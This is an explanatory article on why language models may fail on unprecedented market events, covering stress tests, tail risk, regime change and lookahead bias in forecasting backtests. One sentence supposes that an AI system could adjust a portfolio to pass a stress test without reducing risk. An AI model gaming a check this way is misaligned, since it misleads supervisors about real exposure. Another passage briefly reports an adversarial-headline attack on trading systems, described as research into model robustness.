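# How Language Models Fail on Unprecedented Market Events, and How Stress Tests and Devil's-Advocate Prompts Expose It

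## What a financial stress scenario asks of a language model

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of human writing to produce text in reply to text. Banks and investment funds use such models to read documents, write code and help with research, and a smaller number of people use them to forecast economies or to trade. A stress scenario is a severe but plausible set of economic and financial conditions that a bank or its supervisor applies to a portfolio, or to the whole bank, to find out what it would lose or what would fail. Stress scenarios are relevant to language models whenever someone relies on a model's output about a crisis, or leaves a model in charge of a task when a crisis arrives. A model learns from the record of earlier crises, but costly crises have often differed from earlier ones in some important respect.

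### What language models do in finance now

Most of the work is internal and fairly mundane. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on a survey of 628 firms, vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions. Among the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI and 71% were adopting generative AI, which includes language models. The share adopting agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, was 52%, though more than half of those firms were still running pilots. The most common uses of AI were process automation (79%), data visualisation and software engineering (75% each) and customer support (74%). Credit-risk modelling was at 54%, but these percentages cover every kind of AI, including older statistical methods.

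The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which describes tools that parse company earnings calls, draft the narrative part of a loan file and compare hedging strategies for traders. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) reports that AI suggests research questions to staff at the fund manager Bridgewater. The Bank of England uses AI to forecast GDP and financial distress, and uses language models to extract and query data for its supervisors, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

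UK financial firms are reluctant to let AI trade on its own. In October, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which put AI adoption at 86%. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, contrasted that figure with the limited use of AI in autonomous trading. A Chinese news report on the same survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that 80% of respondents had deployed agents, 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. The sample was small, and the roughly 100 firms in it reported on themselves. Human traders who spoke to St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, cited the risk of rogue agents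 and the value of personal relationships.

However, some trading agents, systems in which a language model decides what to buy or sell, already place orders with real money, according to a research review by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. Still, on these figures, harm in a crisis is more likely to come from a person acting on a model's summary, forecast or scenario.

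### How a model learns, and where the learning stops

In training, a language model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It then adjusts its internal numbers to make the one that actually followed more probable. The developer repeats this over trillions of words, then trains the model further on good answers and on tasks that a computer or a person can score. The basic procedure does not separate facts about the economy from habits of phrasing. The model learns both because both help it predict text.

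The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of the material that the model learned from. That material contains a great deal about the 2008 crisis and very little about a banking panic in a small country. An out-of-distribution event is one unlike that material, but it can be unfamiliar in one respect and ordinary in the others.

One boundary is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. In *The Memorization Problem*, a study that Ren and colleagues include in their review, models reproduced exact values of economic indicators, share indices and returns from before their cutoff, but none from after it. *HindsightBench*, another study in the review, measured actual cutoffs three to six months earlier than vendors stated for 2026 models, and up to eight months earlier for some 2025 models. The cutoff limits only what the model learned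 in training, and a user can still put later news in the prompt or connect the model to a search engine.

### Tail events and the measures of loss

A tail event is a rare, very large market move, at the far end of the distribution of returns. Banks use two standard measures to describe the losses near that end, and the Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international rules for bank capital, defines both. Value at risk (VaR) is the worst expected loss over a given period at a given level of confidence. Expected shortfall is the average of the losses that exceed VaR. If L is the loss, then at 95% confidence

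P(L > VaR) = 5%, and expected shortfall = E[L | L > VaR].

Suppose a portfolio has 100 equally likely outcomes over the next ten days. The five worst are losses of 6%, 7%, 9%, 14% and 24%, and the worst of the other 95 is a loss of 5%. VaR is then 5% and expected shortfall is 12%. If the worst loss were 44%, expected shortfall would rise to 16% but VaR would stay at 5%. Expected shortfall therefore gives more information about the tail, but both figures are only as accurate as the list of outcomes, which someone has to supply.

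*Technology Risk Lessons from the Rise of DeepSeek* (Brown, 2025) explains how risk managers came to add stress tests to these measures. Brown, a former chief risk officer of the hedge fund AQR, writes that after the crash of October 1987 many in the trade concluded that rare events that defied calculation dominated long-run results. With a ten-day VaR at 95%, a firm expects a larger loss in one of every twenty ten-day periods, or about once every ten months. History is a reasonable guide to losses within the VaR limit, but beyond it prices may not exist, counterparties may fail and basic economic relationships may not hold. Risk managers responded by adding stress scenarios, and a common rule of thumb was to set the shock at three to ten times VaR.

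A stress scenario does not need a probability, so its designer can go beyond the historical record. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026) allows for scenarios without a basis in past events when new vulnerabilities have appeared or the data contain no severe crisis. It also describes the reverse stress test, in which a bank starts from a bad outcome, such as insolvency, and works back to the conditions that could produce it.

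### A 60/40 portfolio when bonds stop helping

The size of a shock is often the easy part of a stress scenario. Many investors hold 60% shares and 40% bonds, a mix they call "60/40". If shares return s and bonds return b, this portfolio returns 0.6s + 0.4b.

If shares fall by 20%, a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds loses 12% of its value on the shares. If bonds rise by 5%, as they did in many past crises, the total loss is 10%. If bonds fall by 15%, the total loss is 18%. A language model that is given only the fall in shares, and assumes that bonds will rise as usual, would report little more than half of the loss in the bad case. Borrowing magnifies the error. A fund that had borrowed enough to hold twice its own capital in this mix would lose 20% of that capital if bonds rose and 36% if they fell, before interest.

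Something close to the bad case happened in 2022, when there was a regime change, a lasting change in how economic variables relate to one another. *The Breakdown of the Classic Portfolio Hedge* (Šikić, 2025) studied daily returns from 2007 to 2023 on two funds, one holding shares in large US companies and the other long-dated US government bonds. It used a Markov-switching model, which assumes each market is in one of two hidden states, calm or crisis, each with its own average return and volatility. The model estimates from the returns which state was more likely on each day. For shares, the crisis state had an average return of −0.13% a day and about three times the volatility of the calm state, and it lasted 23 days on average.

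Bonds rallied while shares were in crisis in 2008 and 2020, but in 2022 both markets were in crisis. The yearly correlation between shares and bonds was negative every year from 2007 to 2021, then positive in 2022 and 2023. The usual explanation is that fear of recession pushes shares down and bonds up, whereas surging inflation brings higher interest rates, which hurt both.

Adrian, Kramer and Malik (2026), in *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs*, written for the International Monetary Fund, place the turning point earlier, around the end of 2019. They warn that models calibrated on historical correlations may underestimate the new risks. They are especially concerned about funds that base their borrowing on the old relationship, since these funds could be forced to sell if stocks and bonds fall together.

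Yet 2022 had precedents. In the literature that Šikić reviews, the correlation was strongly positive from 1965 to 1997 and reached 50% to 70% during the oil crises of the 1970s. A statistical model fitted to returns since 2000 would not have reflected this. A language model very probably had accounts of the 1970s in its training text, which is a reason to use one. One has to test whether it would draw on those accounts or on the larger volume of recent writing in which bonds protect investors.

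### New dates, new combinations, new mechanisms

"Unprecedented" covers at least three different situations, and a model might cope with one and fail at another.

Some scenarios are new to the model only in their date. An example is an ordinary recession that begins a year after the training cutoff, in which unemployment rises, profits fall and the central bank cuts interest rates. The model has seen none of the figures, but each step resembles something in its training data, and a prompt with current statistics can supply much of what it lacks. A good forecast here is valuable because it shows that the model can apply a familiar pattern without having read the outcome.

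In a **new combination**, each shock has happened before, but not together with the others. For example, a fall in share prices might coincide with a surge in inflation and a cyberattack on a large clearing house. Ten kinds of shock make 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples, only some of which have occurred. According to the Maltese financial regulator's *Principles on Stress Testing* (MFSA, 2018), scenarios before the crisis of 2008–2009 were too mild and took too little account of "confluences of events".

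*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) treats the same problem mathematically. Its method makes observed samples more extreme while preserving the configurations of shocks that drive large losses. The method worked on two simulated financial networks. It should be more useful when the data already contain a milder form of the dangerous configuration than when the configuration is missing altogether.

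With **a new mechanism**, the system fails in a way that no one had described. Nobody can give a future example, since describing it would end its novelty, so we have to look at borderline cases. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model, and Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value in a day. As far as Brown knows, no one's stress tests included this event. But he also notes that outsiders with little money have upset industries fairly often, and the risk managers he spoke to said they had underestimated the impact. That sounds more like a familiar mechanism whose size and reach people misjudged.

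A better candidate comes from AI itself. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider many agents, at many firms, that all run on one underlying model. A single fault in that model becomes a shock to every firm at once. Ordinary diversification depends on separate mistakes that partly cancel. If N decisions each have variance σ² and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, their average has variance

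σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

Eight decision-makers reduce the variance to an eighth of the original if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only to 0.475 of the original if ρ = 0.4. At that correlation, adding more decision-makers cannot bring it below 0.4.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry, even for agents that run on different models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, across 21 pairs of models, the part of their trading behaviour that did not correct mispricing was more strongly correlated in pairs with higher average capability. This evidence comes from simulated trading, and no real market crash has yet shown the same pattern. Nagaraj and Lee also describe their numerical parameters as illustrative.

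The shared-model failure also shows that a scenario can be novel to one model and not to another. The training data of a model with a 2020 cutoff would include little or nothing about fleets of trading agents, while the data of a model trained in 2027 may well include the papers on them.

Most tests of language models in finance use scenarios that are new only in their date or in how they combine familiar shocks. Events after the training cutoff are easy to find and have known outcomes for scoring forecasts, but their mechanisms are usually old, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model can handle a new mechanism. Researchers who write scenarios by hand can combine shocks freely, but the shocks themselves are mostly familiar. To test a new mechanism, a researcher must invent a kind of financial failure that is absent from the training text, then decide what counts as a good answer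 without a historical outcome to check it against.

### Testing with a model and testing the model

The phrase "stress testing" has two meanings in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

A language model can be used as a tool for stress-testing a portfolio. A risk manager might ask it to write scenarios, estimate how bonds would respond to a shock, or act as investors in a simulated panic. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) takes this approach to stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a fixed value. The conventional method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws thousands of random shocks from a distribution chosen in advance. Language-model agents can instead respond to the content of the news, selling in a panic when an audit reveals a shortfall but not when developers fix a minor bug. The evidence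 for this approach is still thin. To save money, the large-scale experiments used simpler agents calibrated to the behaviour of language models, and the paper leaves a direct comparison with tests based only on historical data to future work.

A stress test can also test the language model itself. The researcher keeps the task the same, changes the conditions and checks whether the output changes as it should. *Adversarial News*, a study in the review by Ren and colleagues, used look-alike letters and hidden text to alter the headlines that reached trading systems on a single day. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average, and by as much as 17.70. Supervisory stress tests of banks could in principle extend to the models that banks use.

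The 60/40 portfolio can be used in either exercise. A risk manager testing the portfolio asks the model how far bonds would move if shares fell by 20%, then uses the answer to calculate the loss. A researcher testing the model asks the same question twice, once with a recession as the cause of the fall and once with a surge in inflation, and checks whether the bond estimate changes sign. If the estimate is +5% both times, the risk manager's loss figure of 10% reflects the model's default assumption that bonds rise when shares fall, and the bank learns little from it about its exposure to inflation.

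## Why unprecedented events are hard for models trained on the past

A model that predicts a 5% gain for bonds no matter why shares fell may be giving the most common answer in its training text, or it may lack the information to distinguish one kind of crisis from another. There are six main arguments for expecting language models to do badly on unprecedented events. They rest on different premises, each has a gap, and several also apply to human forecasters.

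### The pull towards the typical answer

Since a model learns by predicting the next word, its answers lean towards what people usually write in a similar context. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T,

where each p is the chance of the next word or word fragment, given everything before it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from this formula to study outputs that a model almost never produces.

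The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a scenario. Suppose a crisis runs through five unusual steps, and the model assigns each step a 1 in 5 chance, given the steps before it. Each answer then has a 1 in 3,125 chance of containing all five steps. A risk manager who asks for ten scenarios has about a 0.3% chance of seeing the full sequence.

*When a Black Box meets a Black Swan* (2024) argues that training a model to be accurate and inoffensive further narrows its range of responses. In a crash, the best response may be an unlikely one that this training prevents the model from giving. Many trading strategies built on similarly constrained models might also pick the same supposedly safe share at the same time.

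Every possible next word keeps some probability, so unusual answers become rare but do not disappear. Dorman and colleagues point out that outputs too rare to show up in testing will still appear once enough people use a model.

The prompt also strongly affects the odds. If the risk manager states the first three steps of the crisis, only two remain, and the chance of the full chain rises to 1 in 25. Some questions about rare events don't require an unlikely answer at all. If someone asks for the probability of a crash next month, "2%" may be both the model's most likely answer and a good one. The model's tendency to give typical answers is therefore most worrying for open requests, such as "write a stress scenario" or "what happens next?".

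### Few crashes, and accounts written afterwards

Any record of markets contains few very large falls, so estimates of their probability depend heavily on assumptions. Suppose that daily moves in a share index average zero and have a standard deviation of 1%. If they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, a fall of more than 9% in one day has a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁹. Under a power law, the probability shrinks much more slowly as the fall gets larger. Take one with an exponent of 3, anchored at a 0.5% chance of a fall above 3%:

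P(fall > x) = 0.5% × (3% / x)³, for x of at least 3%.

For a 9% fall this gives 0.5% × 1/27, or about 1 in 5,400 days. With 252 trading days a year, that is about once every 21 years.

At 3%, where the normal distribution gives 0.135%, the power law and the normal distribution differ by a factor of less than four. At 9%, they differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁵. Ten years of data might not show this difference directly, because even if the power law is correct, a ten-year record has a 63% chance of containing no 9% fall. The expected frequency also depends on the power law's exponent. If the probability at 3% is held fixed, an exponent of 2 gives one 9% fall every 7 years, and an exponent of 4 gives one every 64.

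The normal distribution is easy to dismiss after a crash. Project Syndicate's *Black Swans of August* argues that a statistical model is wrong if it makes a financial crisis extremely improbable. But a fixed power law may also mislead. In *Can black swans be tamed with a flexible mean-variance specification?*, Chatzikonstanti and Karoglou examined the main share indices of all OECD countries and found that the frequency of extreme returns varied greatly over two decades.

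A language model learns from text rather than by fitting either curve, and people write far more about crashes than about quiet trading days. The rarity of crashes is therefore less of a problem for a language model than for a statistical model fitted to returns.

However, much of that text was written after the event. Writers who begin an account of the 2008 crisis with subprime mortgages already know which of the thousands of facts available in 2006 mattered. A model trained on such accounts learns which warning signs preceded the crisis, but it is trained on much less text about similar signs that were not followed by one. Training on newspapers and central-bank minutes from before the crash partly corrects this, if the model can connect them with their dates.

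### Disasters in a market that has not changed

In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) propose that rare disasters can happen even in a fixed environment, when people misjudge how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. This disputes the common view that such disasters come from a changing environment. More data may not correct these misjudgements. Their definition covers an event that people treat as impossible, although its true probability is small but above zero, and whose harm people underestimate by more than a set amount.

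A fund that sells insurance against crashes might earn $1 on 999 days out of 1,000 and lose $2,000 on the other day, for an average loss of about $1 a day. A manager who treats the bad day as impossible expects to gain $1 a day, and the fund can fail even if the odds of a crash stay the same.

Lee and colleagues model the real world, the world as people perceive it, and the world as they estimate it from experience. They prove that the estimate converges on the perceived world as experience grows. Under certain conditions, though, the gap between the perceived world and the real one stays above a fixed minimum.

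The paper's main example is Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours. According to the paper, only investors' perception of the firm changed in that time. But the environment arguably did not stay fixed, because in a bank run other investors' beliefs are part of the environment, and their withdrawals bring the bank down. The psychological evidence is also mixed. In the paper's own insurance example, most people pay $15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000, although the expected loss is only $10. They give a rare event too much weight, which conflicts with the hypothesis that people give such events none.

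The paper is about human perception and does not test language models. Still, a model that learns about markets from human writing could inherit the writers' blind spots, and more writing of the same kind would not remove them. If this conjecture is right, the problem would apply even to an event with no new mechanism.

### When the same shock has the opposite effect

A regime change can reverse the sign of a relationship, as it did in 2022, when bonds fell along with shares instead of rising. Suppose that 80% of the share-price falls described in a model's training text were caused by recessions, in which bonds rose by 5%, and 20% by inflation shocks, in which bonds fell by 15%. The most common answer for bonds is a 5% rise and the average is a 1% rise. Neither helps an investor in an inflation shock, because both predict a gain when bonds fall.

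Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, give a general bound for this kind of problem. In simplified form,

expected error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + 2BΔ + sampling error.

B is the largest possible error on a single case. Δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the training cases and the new cases, and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). More training examples of the same kind reduce the sampling error but don't change Δ.

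If the share of inflation shocks rises from 20% to 80%, and the two kinds of case do not overlap, then Δ is 0.6 and the middle term is 1.2B. Since no error can exceed B, the bound guarantees nothing, but this does not show that the model will fail.

When a prompt names inflation as the cause, a model can compare the event with past inflation shocks instead of averaging over regimes. Existing bonds lost value when interest rates rose in the 1970s, just as they did in 2022. The relationship between shares and bonds did change sign, but it is looser than the one between interest rates and bond prices. The argument that models average over regimes is strongest in the early weeks of a new regime, when nobody can yet state the cause with confidence. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics makes a similar point about the onset of crises in his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026),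 which warn that misclassification becomes more likely when regimes shift.

### Markets that respond to the models in them

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated from past data reflects how people behaved under past policies, so it may break down when the policy changes and people adapt. Danielsson cites this argument, known as the Lucas critique, when discussing bank regulation. An AI system could adjust a portfolio to pass a stress test without changing the underlying risk, and the test results would then no longer be a reliable measure of that risk. Forecasts have the same problem, because traders who act on a forecast change the prices it was meant to predict.

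*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to analyse how financial institutions respond to a shock. Each institution can run, by selling assets and withdrawing funding, or stay. Running is the right decision only if a crisis follows, which depends largely on what the other institutions do.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how delicate the choice is. Say that staying earns a bank 1 if the others stay and costs it 10 if they run, while selling immediately earns nothing. If p is the probability that the others run, the expected gain from staying is

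(1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p,

which is positive only when p is below about 9%. A bank whose model puts p at 5% stays, and one whose model puts it at 12% sells. The true value of p depends on how the other institutions and the authorities would react in a serious crisis, and Danielsson and Uthemann argue that no dataset contains those reactions. Danielsson adds that institutions pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the last, so the record of ordinary days reveals little about the day that matters.

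People come to trust AI because it performs well in normal times, and then rely on it in the extreme conditions for which it has the least data. Danielsson calls this "wrong-way risk". Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI would make crises faster and more severe. Speed matters because the first to sell gets the best price. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved early and lost little, while the slower Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion.

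Machines have helped create a new kind of event before. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, attribute the crash of 6 May 2010 to a spontaneous mix of human and machine interactions that took only five minutes. The programs involved were much simpler than today's language models.

This argument depends on how much money the models control. A small investor's model does not move the market, and few British firms expect to let agents trade on their own soon. But Danielsson notes that bank treasuries, which manage the cash a bank needs in a crisis, are already among the largest users of AI in banking. AI systems could also calm the market by staying and buying during a modest shock. A language model was probably trained on text about the Lucas critique and can explain it to a user, but it is much less likely to give the correct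 current value of p.

### Events that nobody can list in advance

A stress test can cover only the events that its designer thinks of. *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Barth and Schreft, 2025), sorts high-impact events by what people knew about them beforehand. A white swan is a known event with a known or estimable probability. A grey swan is a known event whose probability is unknown. A black swan is an event that people had not imagined could happen, or whose meaning they had badly misunderstood.

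On this definition, a black swan differs from a tail event because it is missing from the list of possible outcomes. A tail event, such as the 9% fall in the example above, is on the list and has a probability, even if people disagree about which distribution to use. A better estimate of the distribution's tail exponent would not add a missing event to the list. Once a black swan has happened, it joins the list, and similar events become grey swans.

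It is hard to know how many events are black swans. Barth and Schreft include the Covid-19 pandemic, but Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term, called the pandemic a white swan. Barth and Schreft also acknowledge that events can be sorted only afterwards, so nobody can use the categories to predict where a model will fail. Human experts cannot list black swans in advance either, so the argument gives no reason to think that language models are worse than people at foreseeing them.

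A system can also be prepared for an event without anyone predicting what it will be. Barth and Schreft recommend buffers, backstops and automatic stabilisers, which work whatever the shock is. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to lower its stated confidence when a situation looks unfamiliar.

### Does reasoning step by step help?

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. This could help with a new combination of shocks, because the model would need to know only the individual steps. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 7 × 26. A model that has learned only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can reach the answer through 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

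The method also has a drawback. Zhang and colleagues divide the error into two parts. One is the chance of getting the last step wrong after correct earlier steps. The other comes from earlier mistakes, which leave the model answering the wrong final question. Depending on how stable the process is, the second part can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially.

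Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on two operations, one that replaced each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet and one that moved the first letter of a string to the end. The models scored 100% on sequences of operations they had seen, 0.01% on a new sequence of the same operations, and 0% when an operation itself was new. On the new sequence, the intermediate steps were correct every time but the final answers were almost always wrong, so a convincing explanation was no evidence of a correct answer.

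Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, found much better transfer. They trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on chains of three and five operations on strings of symbols. On chains of nine operations, it scored 90.4% when it wrote out its steps and 5.7% when it did not. In another test, they left one operation out of all the multi-step examples but kept it in the single-step ones. Accuracy on nine-step chains then ranged from 67% to 87%, depending on the operation.

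The training probably explains much of the difference. Liang and colleagues started with a model already trained on a lot of text, used five operations, and had it record the current string and the remaining operations at each step. Without that record, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%. Other results are also mixed. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a model trained on problems of at most four steps generalised to longer ones. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), every model did worse on unfamiliar maps, especially when the start and the goal were farther apart than in training.

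Liang and colleagues also prove a bound that separates a new combination from a new mechanism. Roughly,

final error ≤ C × (sum of step errors + sampling error + sum of shifts in the steps),

where C depends on the length of each step's output but not on the number of steps. If only the combination is new, the shifts are zero. With a new mechanism, at least one step is itself unlike the training data, and the bound gets worse by the size of that shift.

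Steps in economic reasoning are also less certain than operations on letters. If errors are independent, a score of 90.4% over nine steps means about 98.9% accuracy per step. Under the same assumption, an economist or a model that gets each inference right 90% of the time would complete a nine-step chain correctly only 39% of the time.

### The case for transfer by analogy

The best reason for optimism is that new crises resemble old ones in some ways. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves trace crises to the same three vulnerabilities: borrowing, shortages of ready cash, and poor information about who owes what to whom. The mechanisms differ, but a model trained on accounts of centuries of crises has many examples of these vulnerabilities and may recognise them in a new form.

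Danielsson's slides describe a hoax from 1814, when a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead. The London market rallied before the hoax was exposed. Today a fake video could convince depositors that a bank is failing. Even if a model had never read about a bank run that started with a fake video, it could use the 1814 case to reason about one. It could infer from the analogy that prices can move before anyone checks the facts, but not how fast the deposits would leave.

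A model can also search for recent information, such as yesterday's bond prices or the central bank's latest decision, which largely makes up for training data that ends before the current date. Search is less useful in the first hours of a new kind of crisis, when there are few reliable explanations and some reports may be false. Search also can't find decisions that other banks have not yet made.

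These arguments give little reason to expect a model with current data to fail on an ordinary recession after its training cutoff. Failure is more of a concern when an event involves a new mechanism or when the outcome depends on how other institutions respond. The evidence from step-by-step reasoning is fairly encouraging for new combinations, but it comes from tasks in which every step has one right answer.

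Real crashes are too rare to settle the matter quickly. If a market falls 9% once every 21 years, it would take about 210 years to produce ten such falls. Pooling markets adds fewer independent crashes than it might seem to, because many markets fall together.

An experiment with two invented crises would be more informative. The first would read like 2008, with mortgages and failing banks, but its rules would ensure that no one had to sell. The second would use unfamiliar institutions and vocabulary, but falling prices would force indebted owners to sell, which would push prices down further. A model that applies what it learned by analogy should predict a spiral of selling only in the second crisis, while a model that follows the typical text should predict one only in the first.

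To test a new mechanism in the same way, researchers could train two otherwise identical models and remove every document about the mechanism from the training data of one. If both did equally well on a plain description of the mechanism, that would be strong evidence for transfer. The removal would have to be thorough, because in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, models quickly learned unseen operations once about 0.015% of the data used for further training contained them.

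## Economic forecasts: remembering past crises and predicting new ones

A backtest is a test of a forecasting method on past data. Researchers can backtest a language model's grasp of crises by giving it the economic data from before a past crisis and asking what comes next. Backtesting works well enough for a statistical model, because researchers can fit the model to data that end in 2007 and then see what it predicts for 2008. But the training data of a language model released in 2026 include many accounts of 2008, which are hard to remove. The model's forecast may therefore show lookahead bias, which is apparent skill that comes from information about what happened after the forecast date.

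### Why a correct "forecast" of 2008 proves little

Suppose a skilled model with no knowledge of the 2008 crash would predict it 60% of the time, and an unskilled one 10% of the time. The skilled model is six times as likely to predict the crash, so a correct prediction is decent evidence of skill. But if both models have read about the crash and predict it 95% of the time, a correct prediction no longer helps to distinguish them.

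*DatedGPT* (2026) raises the same doubt about backtests of 2008, and Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, turn it into a formal result. Write θ for the internal numbers of a model trained on everything, and θₜ for the numbers it would have if training had stopped at date t. For a question Q, the researcher wants

Y* = the answer of the model with θₜ to Q,

but can observe only

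Y = the answer of the model with θ to Q, plus an instruction such as "use only data before 2010".

If a model's training data include the outcome of a crisis, one can prove that its forecast of that crisis is compatible with any forecast it might have made without having seen the outcome. If the model predicts a crash, it may have reasoned from earlier data or remembered what happened. A wrong forecast is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have reasoned badly or imitated what forecasters believed at the time.

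The problem also affects tasks other than explicit forecasting. A model trained on text about the 2008 crisis may label a cheerful housing article from 2007 as negative, although a reader in 2007 would have called it optimistic. If a researcher asks for the risks in an old company report, the risks the model labels as serious may depend on which ones later came true.

The result is so strong because it assumes almost nothing about how the model behaves. A researcher willing to assume more, for example that two sets of questions are equally hard, can learn something by comparing them. The tests below all need an assumption of this kind, and their results are only as reliable as that assumption.

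### What the models remember

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also measured how much GPT-4o had memorised. They gave it a date and the name of an economic series, with no other data, and asked for the value. In a separate test, they showed it a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked for the publication date. The model's knowledge cutoff was October 2023.

| What GPT-4o had to supply | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
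|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate (average error) | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth (average error) | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 closing level (average error) | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500 daily direction (share correct) | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Year of the headlines (share correct) | 98.5% | 28.8% |

The figures after the cutoff cover only 17 months of unemployment and six quarters of GDP, which makes it difficult to show that a model has real skill. With 17 observations, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from a coin toss.

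The apparent drop in performance after the cutoff depends on the choice of score too. When the researchers also supplied the two previous closing levels of the S&P 500, the model's average error rose only from 0.50% before the cutoff to 0.64% after it, but the share of directions it predicted correctly fell from 80.8% to 54.4%. The error can stay low even when the model forecasts poorly, because yesterday's close is already a good estimate of today's.

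Telling the model to forget did not reliably help. The researchers told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked for US GDP growth. When the instruction appeared only in the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, the model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was 69% accurate on the rest. It seems to have followed the repeated instruction more closely, but the formal argument still applies because the model may have retained the later data without revealing it.

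Removing names and dates is not a safe alternative. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the right quarter from an anonymised earnings call full of phrases such as "number f%". It identified Apple from all of its anonymised calls, but identified small firms from only 31% of theirs.

Memory can also distort a forecast when the model does not know the exact figures. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recall GDP growth for a past quarter, using only information up to that quarter. Its errors were correlated with the next quarter's surprise, the difference between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. That surprise came after the quarter being recalled, so it should not have affected the model's answer. The model most likely blends neighbouring quarters together.

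Such blending would be most misleading just before a crisis. If growth is 2% in one quarter and −6% in the next, and the model's memory of the first quarter gives 20% weight to the second, it would recall 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × (−6%) = 0.4%. Anyone who took this figure as real-time knowledge would see a slowdown that was not in the data, and might credit the model with spotting the downturn early.

### The same statistics under a false date

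In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested for lookahead bias without knowing what an unbiased forecast would be. They gave a model real economic statistics from a past date and asked for a forecast one year ahead. Then they gave it the same statistics but told it that the date was 15 February 2030. If the model ignored what it knew about later events, the change of date should not have affected its forecast.

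The prompts contained three statistics: the lower bound of the US central bank's interest rate, inflation, and growth in real GDP. The researchers asked for forecasts of each, for 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. They tested three open models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, and collected 100 forecasts for each real date and 100 for the false one. In the main test, they also told the model to use no knowledge from the three years before the forecast date, except the statistics in the prompt.

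To compare each pair of sets, they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic,

D = the largest value of |F_real(x) − F_false(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of forecasts at or below x. If 70 of 100 forecasts under the real date put the interest rate at 0.5% or lower, and only 20 of 100 under the false date do, then D is at least 0.5. The researchers shuffled the "real" and "false" labels 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one.

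All three models failed the test for all three indicators, even after a strict correction for testing 80 dates at once. Under this correction, a strong enough difference at a single date makes a model fail overall, so failure does not imply bias at every date. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the pandemic in 2020, the periods that someone testing a model on crises would most want to use.

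The statistics for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. Every model forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates when given the real date than when given the false one. The researchers read 20 responses for each combination of model, indicator and date. The models usually took the numbers as the start of a recession when given the real date, but considered rising inflation the greater danger when given the false one. Kimi-K2 often mentioned events from the years it was supposed to ignore. DeepSeek's explanations were harder to fault. It reasoned plausibly that such a low interest rate pointed to a weak economy, but it drew a different conclusion from the same rate when the date was given as 2030.

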